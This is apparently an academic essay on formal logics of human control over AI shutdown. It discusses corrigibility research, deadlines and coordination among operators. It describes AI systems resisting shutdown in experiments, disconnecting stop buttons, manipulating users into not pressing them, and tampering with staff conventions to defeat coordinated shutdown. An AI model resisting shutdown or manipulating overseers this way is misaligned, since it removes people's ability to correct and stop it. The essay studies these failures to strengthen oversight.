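In the shutdown game, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F≤1 off is true in *run*. Suppose instead that after both humans press, the AI spends one round saving its work and another handing over to a backup system before stopping. Then ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F≤3 off is true and ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F≤2 off is false, although ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true in both versions of the game. To convert rounds into minutes, the modeller also has to say how long a round lasts.

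The permanent option also has a bounded version, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F≤k off, which means that at every point, whatever anyone has done so far, the humans can make sure that the AI is off within k rounds. The k rounds are counted from when the humans act, so they don't include the time taken to notice a fault. If operators take ten minutes to notice a fault and three more to stop the AI, it may do damage for thirteen minutes. In the original shutdown game, the humans have no time to notice anything, because the AI can disconnect the button in the first round in which they let it work.

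Often the relevant deadline is an event. If the danger is that the AI will copy itself to another network, the humans need to stop it before it does so:

⟨⟨H⟩⟩(¬copied U (off ∧ ¬copied))

The second ¬copied matters. Without it, the formula would allow the AI to finish copying itself in the same round in which it stops.

Another gap in ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is that being off for a single round is enough to satisfy it. This problem doesn't arise in the original game because no transition leads out of *off*. Where the AI might restart, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F⟨⟨H⟩⟩G off is a better requirement. It means the humans can bring about a state from which they can keep the AI off, while remaining free to restart it.

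Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, deal with both problems by choosing which states count as safe. They model shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the AI cannot leave once it enters them. A modeller can restrict this set to states in which the AI shut down within five minutes of deployment, or did so without creating any remote subagents. They warn about an AI that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles a safe one but which it can leave.

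### Translating two statements from Microsoft

According to Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in October 2026 that an authorised person should "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task". For a particular person i and a limit of k rounds, one translation is:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(task → (⟨⟨i⟩⟩F≤k paused ∧ ⟨⟨i⟩⟩F≤k off))

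Here *task* is true while the model is working on a task. The word "always" becomes ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G, because a shutdown option that the model could remove would be of little use. "Mid-task" requires a deadline k that is short compared with the task, so that the model stops before it finishes.

The formula uses ∧ for Nadella's "or" because the person is supposed to have both abilities. A literal translation, ⟨⟨i⟩⟩F≤k(paused ∨ off), would be true even if the model determined which of the two happened. Someone who only wanted to pause the model might then lose the work in progress because it shut off instead.

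"An authorised person" is harder to translate. If it means one particular person, such as the head of security, that person must always be reachable. If it means that at every moment some authorised person can stop the model, but not necessarily the same one each time, the formula needs an "or" over the authorised people inside G. This reading fits a rota. If it means that each authorised person can stop the model, an intruder with any one of their passwords could stop it too.

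The shutdown game fails all these versions in *run*, before the AI has done anything, because neither human can stop the AI alone. A company that requires two people to approve a shutdown would have to interpret "an authorised person" as a pair of people.

Nadella also wants companies to assume that any advanced model they deploy could be compromised, which matches ATL's requirement that a strategy work against everything the AI could do. He wants the controls on what a model can access and do to sit outside the model. In the shutdown game, this would mean removing *disconnect* from the AI's available actions, so the humans would always have the option to shut it down.

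Microsoft had taken another approach a month earlier, in a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars them from resisting shutdown. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a 37-page document meant to guide model development from 2027.

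A rule of this kind concerns which of its available actions a model takes. In the shutdown game, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true, so the AI can follow a rule against removing the humans' option. But ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off remains false even if the AI follows the rule perfectly, because *disconnect* is still available to it. The rule's wording also matters, because an AI that disconnects the button before anyone tries to press it might not count as resisting a shutdown, even though it leaves the humans unable to order one.

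### What an AI would want to do

The formulas describe what humans could force, whatever the AI wanted. Research on the *shutdown problem* mostly concerns how to design an AI that won't try to resist. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Soares and colleagues originally framed the problem in 2015 as one of building *corrigible* agents, which:

- tolerate or assist their programmers' attempts to alter them or turn them off
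- do not manipulate or deceive their programmers
- tend to repair safety measures that break
- preserve their programmers' ability to correct them or shut them down

The last condition requires the AI to be disposed to protect the ability that ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off expresses. Thorstad sets this condition aside and focuses on whether an AI complies with requests to shut down.

In Thornley's 2024 version of the problem, an AI can leave a shutdown button alone or make it more or less likely that someone presses it. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, an AI that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably choose to make pressing less likely. One assumption is that the AI does not care about interfering with the button in itself. Thorstad objects that this becomes implausible once a human has asked the AI to stop, because an AI that respects human preferences would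 mind defying the request and should also treat it as evidence that carrying on may be dangerous.

Whoever is right about the AI's motives, the theorem assumes that the AI has some action that makes pressing less likely. The game determines whether the AI has such an action and whether the humans can still succeed if the AI takes it. In the shutdown game, *disconnect* is such an action. It defeats a press planned for the next round but doesn't stop two humans who press now. Without *disconnect*, the AI has one fewer way to act on a wish to survive, but it may still persuade a human to wait.

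An experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, shows how much behaviour can change while abilities stay the same. They gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 percent.

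The instructions changed what the models did, but the models could have evaded the script throughout. A rate of 0 percent is therefore evidence of how a model tends to act under one set of instructions, not that the script could stop it. A rate of 95 percent doesn't show that people could not have stopped the models by other means, such as ending the process from outside. Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophic situations from the experiment, partly because the task involved no significant harm. He also cites a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, in which explaining to three models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance.

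Gunter and colleagues likewise study what an AI does. Their model allows an AI to have actions that would let it evade shutdown, as long as its policy does not select them. Suppose that, in one environment, all policies that score within some margin of the best possible take fewer than N steps on average to shut down. Gunter and colleagues prove that, in a sufficiently similar environment, all policies within half that margin take fewer than N + 1 steps on average, as long as they do not play dead. This result is useful when people have tested an AI in one setting and want to deploy it in another. It does not imply that they could stop an AI that followed some other policy. *Shutdown instructability*, a stricter standard for not resisting shutdown, also concerns the AI's policy.

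How much the AI's incentives matter depends on which ability formulas are true. If the humans have a permanent shutdown option and a short enough deadline, they can stop even an AI determined to keep running. If only ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true, their future control depends on what the AI chooses to do.

This also affects how much performance is worth giving up to change an AI's incentives. Cullen and colleagues (2026) train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they gain nothing by delaying shutdown. In a small test world that Thorstad describes, an agent collects coins for two steps but can extend the run to five by pressing a button. A perfectly neutral agent extends it half the time, however many more coins the longer run offers, so the loss in performance can be arbitrarily large. That loss is easier to justify where the AI could remove the shutdown option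 than where the humans could stop it anyway.

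## Judging ability against one AI policy or against all possible behaviour

In ATL, humans can force an outcome only if one of their strategies works against everything the model allows the AI to do. A deployed AI system, however, follows one policy. If we build that policy into the model, the AI has no choices left, and "the humans can force φ" means that some human strategy leads to φ against this policy.

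Suppose the AI in the shutdown game always works. The world then never reaches *cut*, so the humans can let the AI run as long as they like and still stop it in any later round. Relative to this policy, they have both safe operation and a permanent option to stop the AI. They don't have both under ATL, which judges ability against everything the AI could do.

Now suppose the AI works for two rounds and disconnects the button in the third. The humans can still stop it by both pressing in any of the first three rounds, because a joint press succeeds even while the AI is disconnecting the button. If they haven't done so by the end of the third round, they can never stop it.

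| Both humans first press in | AI always works | AI disconnects in round 3 | AI may do anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| round 1 | AI stops | AI stops | AI stops |
| round 3 | AI stops | AI stops | no guarantee |
| round 4 | AI stops | AI never stops | no guarantee |

The two policies produce identical behaviour for two rounds. If humans wait to find out which policy they face, they will learn it too late to act on it.

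### Ability against a set of policies

Let P be a set of AI policies that people consider plausible. The humans can force φ *against P* if they have a single strategy that leads to φ whichever policy in P the AI follows. If P contains one policy, this is ability relative to that policy. If P contains every strategy the model allows the AI, it is ATL's ⟨⟨H⟩⟩φ. (Here φ is a temporal goal such as F off, with no strategic operators inside it.)

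Enlarging the set of AI policies can reduce what the humans can force, but never expand it. Suppose that Q contains every policy in P. If the humans can force φ against Q, they have a strategy that leads to φ against every policy in Q, and therefore against every policy in P. The converse fails, because a policy in Q but not in P may defeat every strategy that works against P.

We can use this to compare how much different plans assume about the AI's policy. If the humans wait for k − 1 rounds and both press in round k, they succeed if and only if the AI's policy has it work throughout the first k − 1 rounds. When k = 1, they succeed against every policy. For each further round of work they want from the AI, they have to rule out the policies that disconnect the button in that round.

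The humans may be able to stop each policy in a set without having one strategy that stops them all. In a single simultaneous round of the two-server game, they can stop an AI that always picks server 1, or one that always picks server 2, but no single cut works against both. If the set is empty, it contains no policy that could defeat a human strategy, so every claim of ability against it is true. Contradictory assumptions about an AI leave the set empty, so a modeller who makes them could "prove" that people control the AI completely.

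### Choosing the set

People cannot determine from observed behaviour alone which policies belong in the set. However long an AI has worked without incident, its record is also consistent with a policy of disconnecting the button in the next round. People also need an assumption about how past behaviour carries over to new situations.

Gunter and colleagues study two such assumptions. The first is that the AI's policy is close to optimal for a known reward function. They acknowledge that this doesn't cover an AI that has learned a different objective from the one its developers trained it on. The second is that the model is a fixed function whose output changes only gradually with its input. This suits language models and requires no knowledge of a reward function. They then bound how fast the probability of not shutting down can grow as inputs move away from those that people have tested.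 They allow a small probability of failure because language models typically give every possible next word some chance of appearing, so if P had to include everything such a model could do, it would exclude almost nothing.

We could also assume that the AI is rational. Li, Lorini and Mittelmann (2025), in *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games*, add preferences to concurrent game structures. They call a strategy dominated if the agent has another one that leads to a strictly better course of events whatever the others do. They use this test to restrict the strategies of the coalition whose ability is being judged, but we could also apply it to the AI. In the shutdown game, the test excludes none of the AI's strategies, whatever the AI prefers. If both humans press in the first round, all the AI's strategies lead to the same result, so none of them is strictly better than another against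 every human plan.

Developers can also try to influence which policy the AI ends up with. Hudson (2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) constructs such goals by scoring each action on how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected updates. In navigation puzzles and coding tasks, systems with the new goals accepted shutdown and goal changes, and still performed well when no update came. Results like these are a reason to exclude from P any policy of disconnecting the button, at least in settings similar to the tests.

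### Reasoning from what the AI is aiming at

Goranko and Ju (2022), in *A Logic for Conditional Local Strategic Reasoning*, argue that unconditional ability is seldom the right notion outside zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Most agents pursue goals of their own and do not act just to frustrate somebody else's. Goranko and Ju therefore extend coalition logic with three operators for what B can guarantee in one step, given that A acts to guarantee a goal φ:

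| Kind of ability | Condition for B to be able to guarantee ψ |
|---|---|
| cooperative | A has an action that guarantees φ and leaves B an action that then guarantees ψ |
| reactive | for each action of A that guarantees φ, B has an action that guarantees ψ |
| proactive | B has one action that guarantees ψ alongside every action of A that guarantees φ |

In their example, Bob wants to meet Alice, who is coming to campus to see her supervisor in his office, the library or the café. If Bob knows which place she has chosen, he can go there, which is reactive ability. If he knows only that all three are in the main building, he can wait at its single entrance, which is proactive ability. If Alice knows what Bob wants, she can cooperate by choosing a place where he can find her. Reactive and proactive ability correspond to beta- and alpha-effectivity, except that they consider only the actions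 of A that guarantee A's goal.

*Completeness of two fragments of a logic for conditional strategic reasoning* (Li and Ju, 2024) contains a card game that shows how much a known goal can add to a judgement of ability. Alice and Bob each show one card at the same time. Alice wants the higher first number and Bob wants the higher second number.

| Player | Cards |
|---|---|
| Alice | (6, 3), (5, 8), (1, 9) |
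| Bob | (4, 6), (3, 4), (2, 9) |

Bob has no card that is sure to win, because Alice may show (1, 9). But Alice always loses with that card and always wins with either of her other two. If Bob knows that she will play a card that is sure to win, he can show (2, 9), which has a higher second number than either of those two.

Coalition logic and ATL* cannot express these conditional abilities. Goranko and Ju prove a special case of this by constructing two games in which each coalition has the same powers in one game as in the other. In both, agent a can guarantee p and q together. In the first game, every action of a that guarantees p also guarantees q. In the second, a has an additional action that guarantees only p. This action adds nothing to a's powers, since a could already guarantee p, but it matters to anyone who was counting on q as a side effect. Similarly, an AI might acquire a careless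 way to finish a task that it could already finish carefully. People could then no longer rely on it to be careful, even though its powers might be unchanged.

In the shutdown game, an AI that wants to keep the world out of *cut* has to work. The humans can then guarantee *run* by waiting, which they cannot do without assuming this goal. If the AI instead wants to stay on for the next round, none of its actions guarantees this, because both humans may press. The reactive and proactive conditions then have no actions to check, so they hold for every ψ, even a contradiction. Goranko and Ju mention this effect for impossible goals, but it also occurs here, where the AI can achieve its goal but cannot guarantee it. The operators are therefore uninformative about an AI that pursues a goal it cannot guarantee, which is a serious gap for a safety analysis.

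### The case for each standard

Under ATL's standard, people can lack control over a harmless machine, such as an AI that always works. By the same standard, nobody can get to work by train, because the driver might refuse to leave the station. If almost every useful arrangement fails a requirement, that requirement doesn't help people choose between arrangements.

Policy-relative ability has the opposite fault, since under it people may count as having control that the AI grants and can withdraw. An AI that had always worked properly could disconnect the button after an update or in an unfamiliar situation. Judging ability this way also requires predicting the policy correctly.

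This second problem is worse for shutdown than for most other abilities, because people usually want to stop an AI when it has done something they didn't predict, which is when a guarantee based on their predictions is least reliable. There is therefore a good case for considering everything an AI could do when judging whether people can stop it, and only a set of plausible policies when judging the benefits of letting it run. In the shutdown game, the humans can stop the AI now whatever it does, but they can keep using it safely only if it follows one of the plausible policies. Anyone who claims that they can keep using it safely should also state which policies the claim excludes.

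### People who could press the button but won't

Under both standards, the humans count as able to do something if they have a strategy that succeeds, even if they would never follow it. Suppose an AI convinces H1 and H2 that stopping it would be a disaster, so they never press. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is still true, because they could both press. Building the AI's policy into the model doesn't change this, because pressing would also succeed against a policy of persuasion.

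One response within ATL is to remove anyone the AI might manipulate from the human coalition and count them among the coalition's opponents. If that applies to H1, H2 alone cannot force *off*. If it applies to both humans, the coalition is empty and can guarantee only what is inevitable. This is cautious, but it treats a person who is open to persuasion as an enemy who will do whatever harm they can.

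Another approach is to model what people would actually do. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, trace one version of it, *non-obstruction*, to a 2020 post by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. Let pol(G) be the strategy that people would in fact follow if their goal were G. Let V_G(on) be how well they would achieve G on average if they switched the AI on and followed pol(G), given the AI's policy, and let V_G(off) be how well they would do if they left it off. The AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every G in the set:

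V_G(on) ≥ V_G(off)

Switching on a non-obstructive AI leaves people no worse off for any of the goals they might have had. Leaving the button connected does not count in an AI's favour if the AI talks everyone out of pressing it, because pol(G) describes what people would do, not the best they could do. The range of goals matters because people who would make the same choice whatever they had originally wanted have probably been manipulated. The comparison also depends on what would happen without the AI. If another system were about to cause a catastrophe, an AI that caused an equally bad one instead would count as non-obstructive.

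### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt develop the idea with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Their *shutdown problem* contains a chain of five:

1. the AI's first decision
2. the human's request, either to shut down or to continue
3. the AI's second decision
4. whether the AI, including any subagents, shuts down
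5. the human's utility, a number for how well things turn out for them

ATL lets the humans choose any strategy. Here, however, the request depends in a fixed way on what the human has observed, and the AI's first decision can influence those observations.

The definitions concern the AI's policy:

- The AI is *obedient* if it would certainly shut down on request. The test sets the request to "shut down" from outside the model, so it includes cases where the human would not have asked.
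- The human is *vigilant* if they request shutdown whenever, given what they know and what the AI will in fact do, shutting down has a higher expected utility than letting it continue. The AI *ensures vigilance* if the human is certain to be vigilant.
- The AI is *cautious* if shutting it down has an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral level.

A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets all three conditions. Without caution, an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant human would have no reason to stop it. A policy is *shutdown aligned* if the AI shuts down whenever continuing would be worse in expectation, whether or not anyone asks it to.

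The running example in Carey and Everitt is a chatbot that is equally likely to be good or bad for its user. If it keeps running, the user gains 1 in the good case and loses 1 in the bad case. If it shuts down, the user gets 0. Left alone, the user asks for shutdown exactly when the chatbot is bad for them, but manipulation reverses the request. The first and third policies below are theirs, and the second shows the gap in ability-based control:

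| Policy | Obedient? | Ensures vigilance? | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| don't manipulate, obey | yes | yes | 1/2 |
| manipulate, obey | yes | no | −1/2 |
| manipulate, do the opposite of the request | no | yes | 1/2 |

Under the second policy, the user can stop the chatbot at any time by asking, which counts in ATL as complete control over shutdown. Yet the chatbot runs exactly when running is bad for the user, because the manipulated user asks it to continue. This policy doesn't ensure vigilance, so it doesn't meet the definition of shutdown instructability. The third policy counts as ensuring vigilance only because the chatbot always shuts down when it should, so the user never needs to ask.

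Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy has an expected utility of at least zero. Whenever shutting down would be better than continuing, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient AI complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The policy therefore does at least as well on average as an immediate shutdown, which has an expected utility of at least zero by the caution condition.

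A policy that is cautious and shutdown aligned has the same guarantee, so average benefit alone doesn't rule out the chatbot that does the opposite of each request. But suppose the user's values change and the user now cares only about being obeyed, gaining 1 if the chatbot obeys and losing 1 if it doesn't. The disobedient chatbot then scores −1, while one that always shuts down scores 0 because it matches the request half the time.

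Carey and Everitt call a policy non-obstructive if it does at least as well as shutdown after each of a given set of changes to the human's values and behaviour. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive for all changes that preserve vigilance. This is a substantial restriction because it excludes any change of values that leads people to pay less attention to the AI. The theorem also doesn't require caution, so a non-obstructive AI may still make itself indispensable.

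The definition is also hard to put into practice. Carey and Everitt examine three existing ways to design an AI's objective and find that each yields shutdown instructability only under strong assumptions. They propose instead to optimise the AI's performance with obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility, and designers who could specify that could build an AI to maximise it and would need instructions much less. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having other AI systems debate a plan's merits in front of the human, though they expect that some existing methods would not guarantee vigilance.

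Even full shutdown instructability allows some manipulation. It rules out threats, deception and withheld information that would prevent a request for shutdown when one is needed, but the AI can still influence people's moods, preferences or instructions on other matters, provided that letting it continue is better in expectation than stopping it. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. By the same reasoning, an AI could persuade people to grant it access that adds *disconnect* to its available actions, as long as the expected benefits outweighed the risk.

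## Groups that cannot coordinate or cannot see the whole situation

The formula ⟨C⟩φ is true whenever the members of C have some joint action that guarantees φ, even if they cannot agree on that action, do not know that it works, or do not want to carry it out. People may therefore fail to stop an AI that they can stop in this sense, even when the AI does not resist.

### Two generals and two buttons

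*The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* (Hawke 2017) describes two generals whose armies are on separate hills above an enemy fortress. Neither army can win alone, but they are certain to win if they attack at the same time. In coalition logic the generals can force victory, because "both attack at dawn" is a winning joint action. "Both attack at noon" is another, so if the generals cannot communicate and have no earlier agreement, each has to guess which time the other will choose. Hawke calls a game *tacit* if coalition members cannot communicate and *vocal* if they can do so at will. He argues that coalition logic and ATL in effect assume a vocal game.

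The same problem arises in the shutdown game if we add a second button. Suppose H1 and H2 each press the left or right button, and the AI stops exactly when they press the same one, regardless of its own action.

| H1 | H2 presses left | H2 presses right |
|---|---|---|
| left | off | run |
| right | run | off |

The formula ⟨H⟩off is true because both humans can press left. But if they cannot talk and each picks a button at random, they stop the AI only half the time.

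With n people and k buttons, the chance that everyone picks one particular button is k^(−n), so the chance that they all press the same one, whichever it is, is k · k^(−n) = k^(1−n). For ten people and two buttons this is 1/512, or about 0.2 percent, yet ⟨H⟩off remains true. If failed attempts do no harm, two people need two rounds on average and ten people need 512. If the AI can disconnect the buttons after a failed attempt, they have only one try.

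### Ability without communication

Hawke adds a second operator to coalition logic, ((C))φ, which means that C can force φ in the next step even if its members cannot communicate. He assumes that the members all serve the group's goal, understand the game, and never choose an action that is certain to defeat the goal, and that this is *common knowledge* among them: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In a game with two players, the pair can force φ without communicating if at least one of them has an action that guarantees φ once both have ruled out the actions that are certain to defeat it.

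In the original shutdown game, the AI's action doesn't affect whether a joint press succeeds, so we can treat shutdown as a game between the two humans. Waiting is self-defeating if the goal is *off*, so each human can count on the other to press, and ((H))off is true. With two buttons, neither action is self-defeating and neither guarantees success, so ((H))off is false.

Coalition logic cannot express this difference. Suppose the humans in the two-button game may also wait. Every coalition then has the same power over shutdown as in a game with one button, because either human can keep the AI running by waiting and both together can stop it. Hawke uses a pair of games like this to prove that no formula of coalition logic is equivalent to ((C))φ. So a complete list of what every coalition can force doesn't show whether people need to talk to each other first.

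The new operator also lacks monotonicity, so a group may be able to force a result without being able to force something that follows from it. Suppose that the AI's records survive if both humans press left but not if both press right. If their goal is to stop the AI and save the records, pressing right cannot achieve it, so both press left. If they only want to stop the AI, either button could work, and each has to guess which one the other will press. So ((H))(off ∧ saved) is true and ((H))off is false. People who only want to stop the AI could adopt the narrower goal, but this helps only if each expects the other to adopt it too.

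The abilities of different people do not always combine either. Suppose that, in the earlier example of two data centres, the AI no longer shuts itself down anywhere, and there are two operators, each with time to cut the power in only one centre.

| H1 | H2 cuts power in the east | H2 cuts power in the west |
|---|---|---|
| cuts power in the east | only east has stopped | both have stopped |
| cuts power in the west | both have stopped | only west has stopped |

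Superadditivity implies that the two operators together can stop both centres, but if they cannot talk, they may both go to the same one. Hawke's counterexample has the same pattern. If H1 could reach only the east and H2 only the west, they would not need to talk, because each would have only one useful thing to do. Giving people access to more switches can therefore make them worse at acting together.

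Some principles of coalition logic still hold when the members of a group cannot communicate. Whatever one person can guarantee alone, a pair that includes this person can also guarantee without communicating. Hawke gives a complete set of axioms for two-player games. One of them implies that if neither player can force or block φ alone, the pair cannot force φ without communicating. In the game with one button, each human can block shutdown by waiting, so pressing is the obvious choice for anyone who wants the AI to stop.

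### Why a third player complicates the definition

Hawke's definition does not extend simply to three players. In his counterexample, two players form a coalition and the third is an outsider, whom we can take to be the AI. Suppose each human can either pull a lever or send the AI a request to stop. If both pull their levers, the AI stops. Otherwise, the AI decides whether to stop. Intuitively, the humans can force a stop without talking, because pulling both levers is the only plan that the AI cannot defeat. But the original definition doesn't rule out sending a request, because the AI might comply. Pulling one lever then guarantees nothing, since the other human might send a request, so the definition wrongly implies that the humans cannot force a stop.

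Hawke tentatively proposes that members should also rule out any action that is not part of a joint action guaranteeing the coalition's goal. This excludes requests and gives the right answer here. It agrees with the original definition in two-player games.

The repair still misses some groups that could succeed without talking. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017), in *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, give the example of three robbers who want to steal a cake from a bakery. Casper has a crowbar for the front door, Jonathan has a lantern for the dark basement, and Jesper has the ladder they need to reach the cake. A constable scatters them, and each has to choose an entrance alone. They get the cake if Jesper and Casper both go to the front door, or if Jesper and Jonathan both go to the basement.

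No robber has an action that is certain to fail or certain to succeed, so the robbers lack the ability under Hawke's definition. But the front door is never worse for Casper than the basement and is sometimes better, and the reverse is true for Jonathan. If both act on this, Jesper will find a way in wherever he goes. Hawke sketches a stronger operator that covers such cases by repeatedly removing any action that is never better than another and sometimes worse. People count as having more ability under this operator because it assumes that they reason better, which may be unsafe to rely on in an emergency.

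### Conventions and focal points

Better reasoning alone does not solve the two-button game. Goranko and colleagues consider methods of reasoning that ignore the names of the options and of the players. Swapping the names "left" and "right" leaves the game unchanged, so any such method that allows H1 to press left must also allow H1 to press right, and the same goes for H2. The two can therefore still press different buttons.

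In practice, people use names and other details that the game form omits. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a *focal point*. For example, friends who lose each other in a city might all go to the main railway station. A convention, such as the rule that oncoming drivers both swerve to the right, can serve the same purpose. In the two-button game, a company could write "emergency stop: use this one" above the left button.

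This is a good reply to the claim that people cannot coordinate, but the ability now depends on the convention. An AI that helps write the staff's instructions could tamper with the convention by telling H1 to use the left button and H2 to use the right. A printed notice that both can see is harder to tamper with. The convention also makes the humans predictable. This is harmless if the AI cannot interfere with the buttons, but if it can disable one in advance, it will know which to choose.

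Without a convention, two people may fail to coordinate even when one option stands out. Suppose there are one red button and two blue ones, and the AI stops if both humans press red or both press blue, even if they press different blue buttons. H1 may choose red because it is unique. H2 may choose blue because a person who picks at random is twice as likely to press blue as red. Both arguments are sensible, but the AI doesn't stop if the humans act on different ones. Goranko and colleagues use a game with this structure to argue that at least one of the two principles cannot be a requirement of pure rationality.

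### Members with aims of their own

So far, every member has served the group's goal. Suppose instead that two rival companies each run an AI that only its owner can shut down. Together the companies can shut down both systems, but neither wants to be the only one to shut its system down.

Enqvist and Goranko (2020), in *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games*, introduce an operator that assigns a goal to every coalition. The resulting formula is true if there is one plan, with a strategy for each agent, such that each coalition's part of the plan guarantees its goal whatever everyone else does. ATL's ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ is the special case in which only C has a goal. The companies' aims can be written as follows:

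| Coalition | Goal | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| both companies | F(off₁ ∧ off₂) | both systems eventually stop |
| company 1 | G(off₁ → off₂) | its system is never the only one off |
| company 2 | G(off₂ → off₁) | its system is never the only one off |

This follows the pattern of an example in which Alice and Bob want to exchange passwords, but neither wants to hand one over and get nothing in return.

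No plan meets all three goals if each company controls only its own system. Any plan that stops both systems must have a first round in which at least one company, say company 1, shuts down. If company 2 breaks the agreement in that round and keeps running, only company 1 has stopped. A joint switch solves the problem if it permanently stops both systems when both companies turn their keys and otherwise does nothing. The ATL formula ⟨⟨{1, 2}⟩⟩F(off₁ ∧ off₂) is true with or without the switch, so it doesn't show why the companies would want one.

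The order of moves can also matter. Enqvist and Goranko adapt a puzzle in which three sheep and three wolves must cross a river in a boat that holds two animals, and the wolves eat any sheep they outnumber. The animals have a plan that gets them all across safely if the wolves follow it. But if all the animals choose their moves at the same time, no such plan also protects the sheep from wolves that break it. For instance, if the plan begins with a sheep and a wolf crossing together and the wolf stays behind, two sheep are left with three wolves. If the wolves have to choose first in each round, the sheep can respond in time to any wolf that breaks the plan.

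Enqvist and Goranko call a plan a *co-equilibrium* if it achieves the common goal when everyone follows it, and guarantees each follower's own goal even if everyone else deviates. They prefer this to Nash equilibrium when agents either win or lose, because a losing agent can't do worse by breaking the plan. They grant that often no plan can satisfy everyone. If we apply the idea to shutting down an AI, shutdown has to be the humans' own goal for the guarantee to hold even if the AI deviates. If we assign that goal to all agents, including the AI, the plan may rely on the AI to do its part.

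Researchers have also studied whether a distribution of power is stable whatever people want. In *Nash Consistent Representation of Constitutions*, Peleg, Peters and Storcken (2001) treat a constitution as an effectivity function and look for game forms that give each group its constitutional powers and have a Nash equilibrium for all possible preferences. In *Axiomatising Nash-Consistent Coalition Logic*, Hansen and Pauly (2002) add a rule to coalition logic that guarantees this kind of stability.

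Both works respond to a paradox of Gibbard's. For example, two people may each have the right to choose the colour of their own shirt. If one wants the shirts to match and the other wants them to differ, one of them always has a reason to change. Two companies would be in the same position if each could switch its own AI on or off, and one wanted to match its rival while the other wanted to differ.

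However, an outcome can be stable even when people do not use a power they have. In the original shutdown game, "both wait" can be a Nash equilibrium even if both humans want to stop the AI, because neither can stop it by pressing alone.

### What members know

People may also fail because they cannot see which action would work. Jamroga describes a robber in front of a vault with a one-digit code, either 0 or 1, which a guard sets every morning. In ATL the robber can force the vault open with the strategy "enter 0 if the code is 0, and 1 if it is 1", but he cannot follow it because he doesn't know the code. To exclude such strategies, we can require a strategy to be *uniform*, meaning that it prescribes the same action in all situations the agent cannot tell apart. No uniform strategy guarantees that the robber opens the vault.

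van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2003), in *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, extended ATL with operators for knowledge, but these do not solve the problem by themselves. As Jamroga points out, the robber even counts as *knowing* that he can open the vault, since he knows that some strategy works for each code. The strategies themselves have to be uniform.

Control requires more than a uniform strategy, because the agent may not know which strategy will succeed. In another of Jamroga's examples, a man at a shooting gallery knows that a rubber duck is in one of two cells, but not which. "Shoot left" is a uniform strategy, and it is certain to succeed if the duck is on the left. An observer who knew where the duck was could say that the man is able to hit it, but the man could not identify this strategy himself. A stricter definition requires a strategy that succeeds in every situation the agent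 considers possible. The man has one if he can look first and remember what he saw. This definition is the right one for operators facing an AI, and it takes into account the time they need to look.

For a group, it matters whose knowledge we count. Suppose that one of four switches stops the AI, and that they are arranged in two rows and two columns. H1 knows the row of the working switch and H2 knows its column. Neither can identify it alone, but they can if they pool what they know, which logicians call *distributed knowledge*. A strategy that only their pooled knowledge identifies is useful only if they have time to talk. (With hidden information and memory, no algorithm can check such claims about groups in general.)

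Sometimes it isn't even enough for everyone to know the plan. If H1 is unsure whether H2 has received it, and pressing alone would alert the AI, H1 may hold back. The two generals have the same problem if their messengers might be captured. Whoever sends the last message cannot be sure that it arrived, so no number of confirmations gives them common knowledge of the time of attack. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge note that a public announcement can create common knowledge in a single step. An alarm that all the operators hear together is therefore better than a chain of private messages.

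### What "humanity can force φ" should mean

If H contains everyone alive, ⟨H⟩off is true of almost any AI that depends on data centres, since billions of people acting together could cut off the data centres' power. Its truth therefore offers little reassurance. Learning that ⟨H⟩off was false would be much more informative, because then communication and goodwill would not help unless they gave people new actions. ⟨H⟩φ is best understood as an upper limit on what people can achieve.

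A claim meant to support safety should name a particular group, preferably a small one. Any larger group that includes it can enforce the same outcomes in the formal model, but may be harder to organise in practice. The group needs a plan that achieves φ by a stated deadline whatever the AI does, and each member's part must depend only on what that member will know at the time. The members also need common knowledge of which plan to follow, through communication or a convention that the AI cannot disrupt.

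Motives are harder to include. Requiring that nobody loses by doing their part, even if others fail to do theirs, would be too strict, because some people would accept a personal loss to stop a dangerous AI. But if a plan relies on someone being willing to do that, the claim should say who. In the two-button game, a label on one button provides the missing convention. The rival companies need a joint switch, or reason to believe that one of them would be willing to stop first.

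## Measuring degrees of power: voting indices and probabilities

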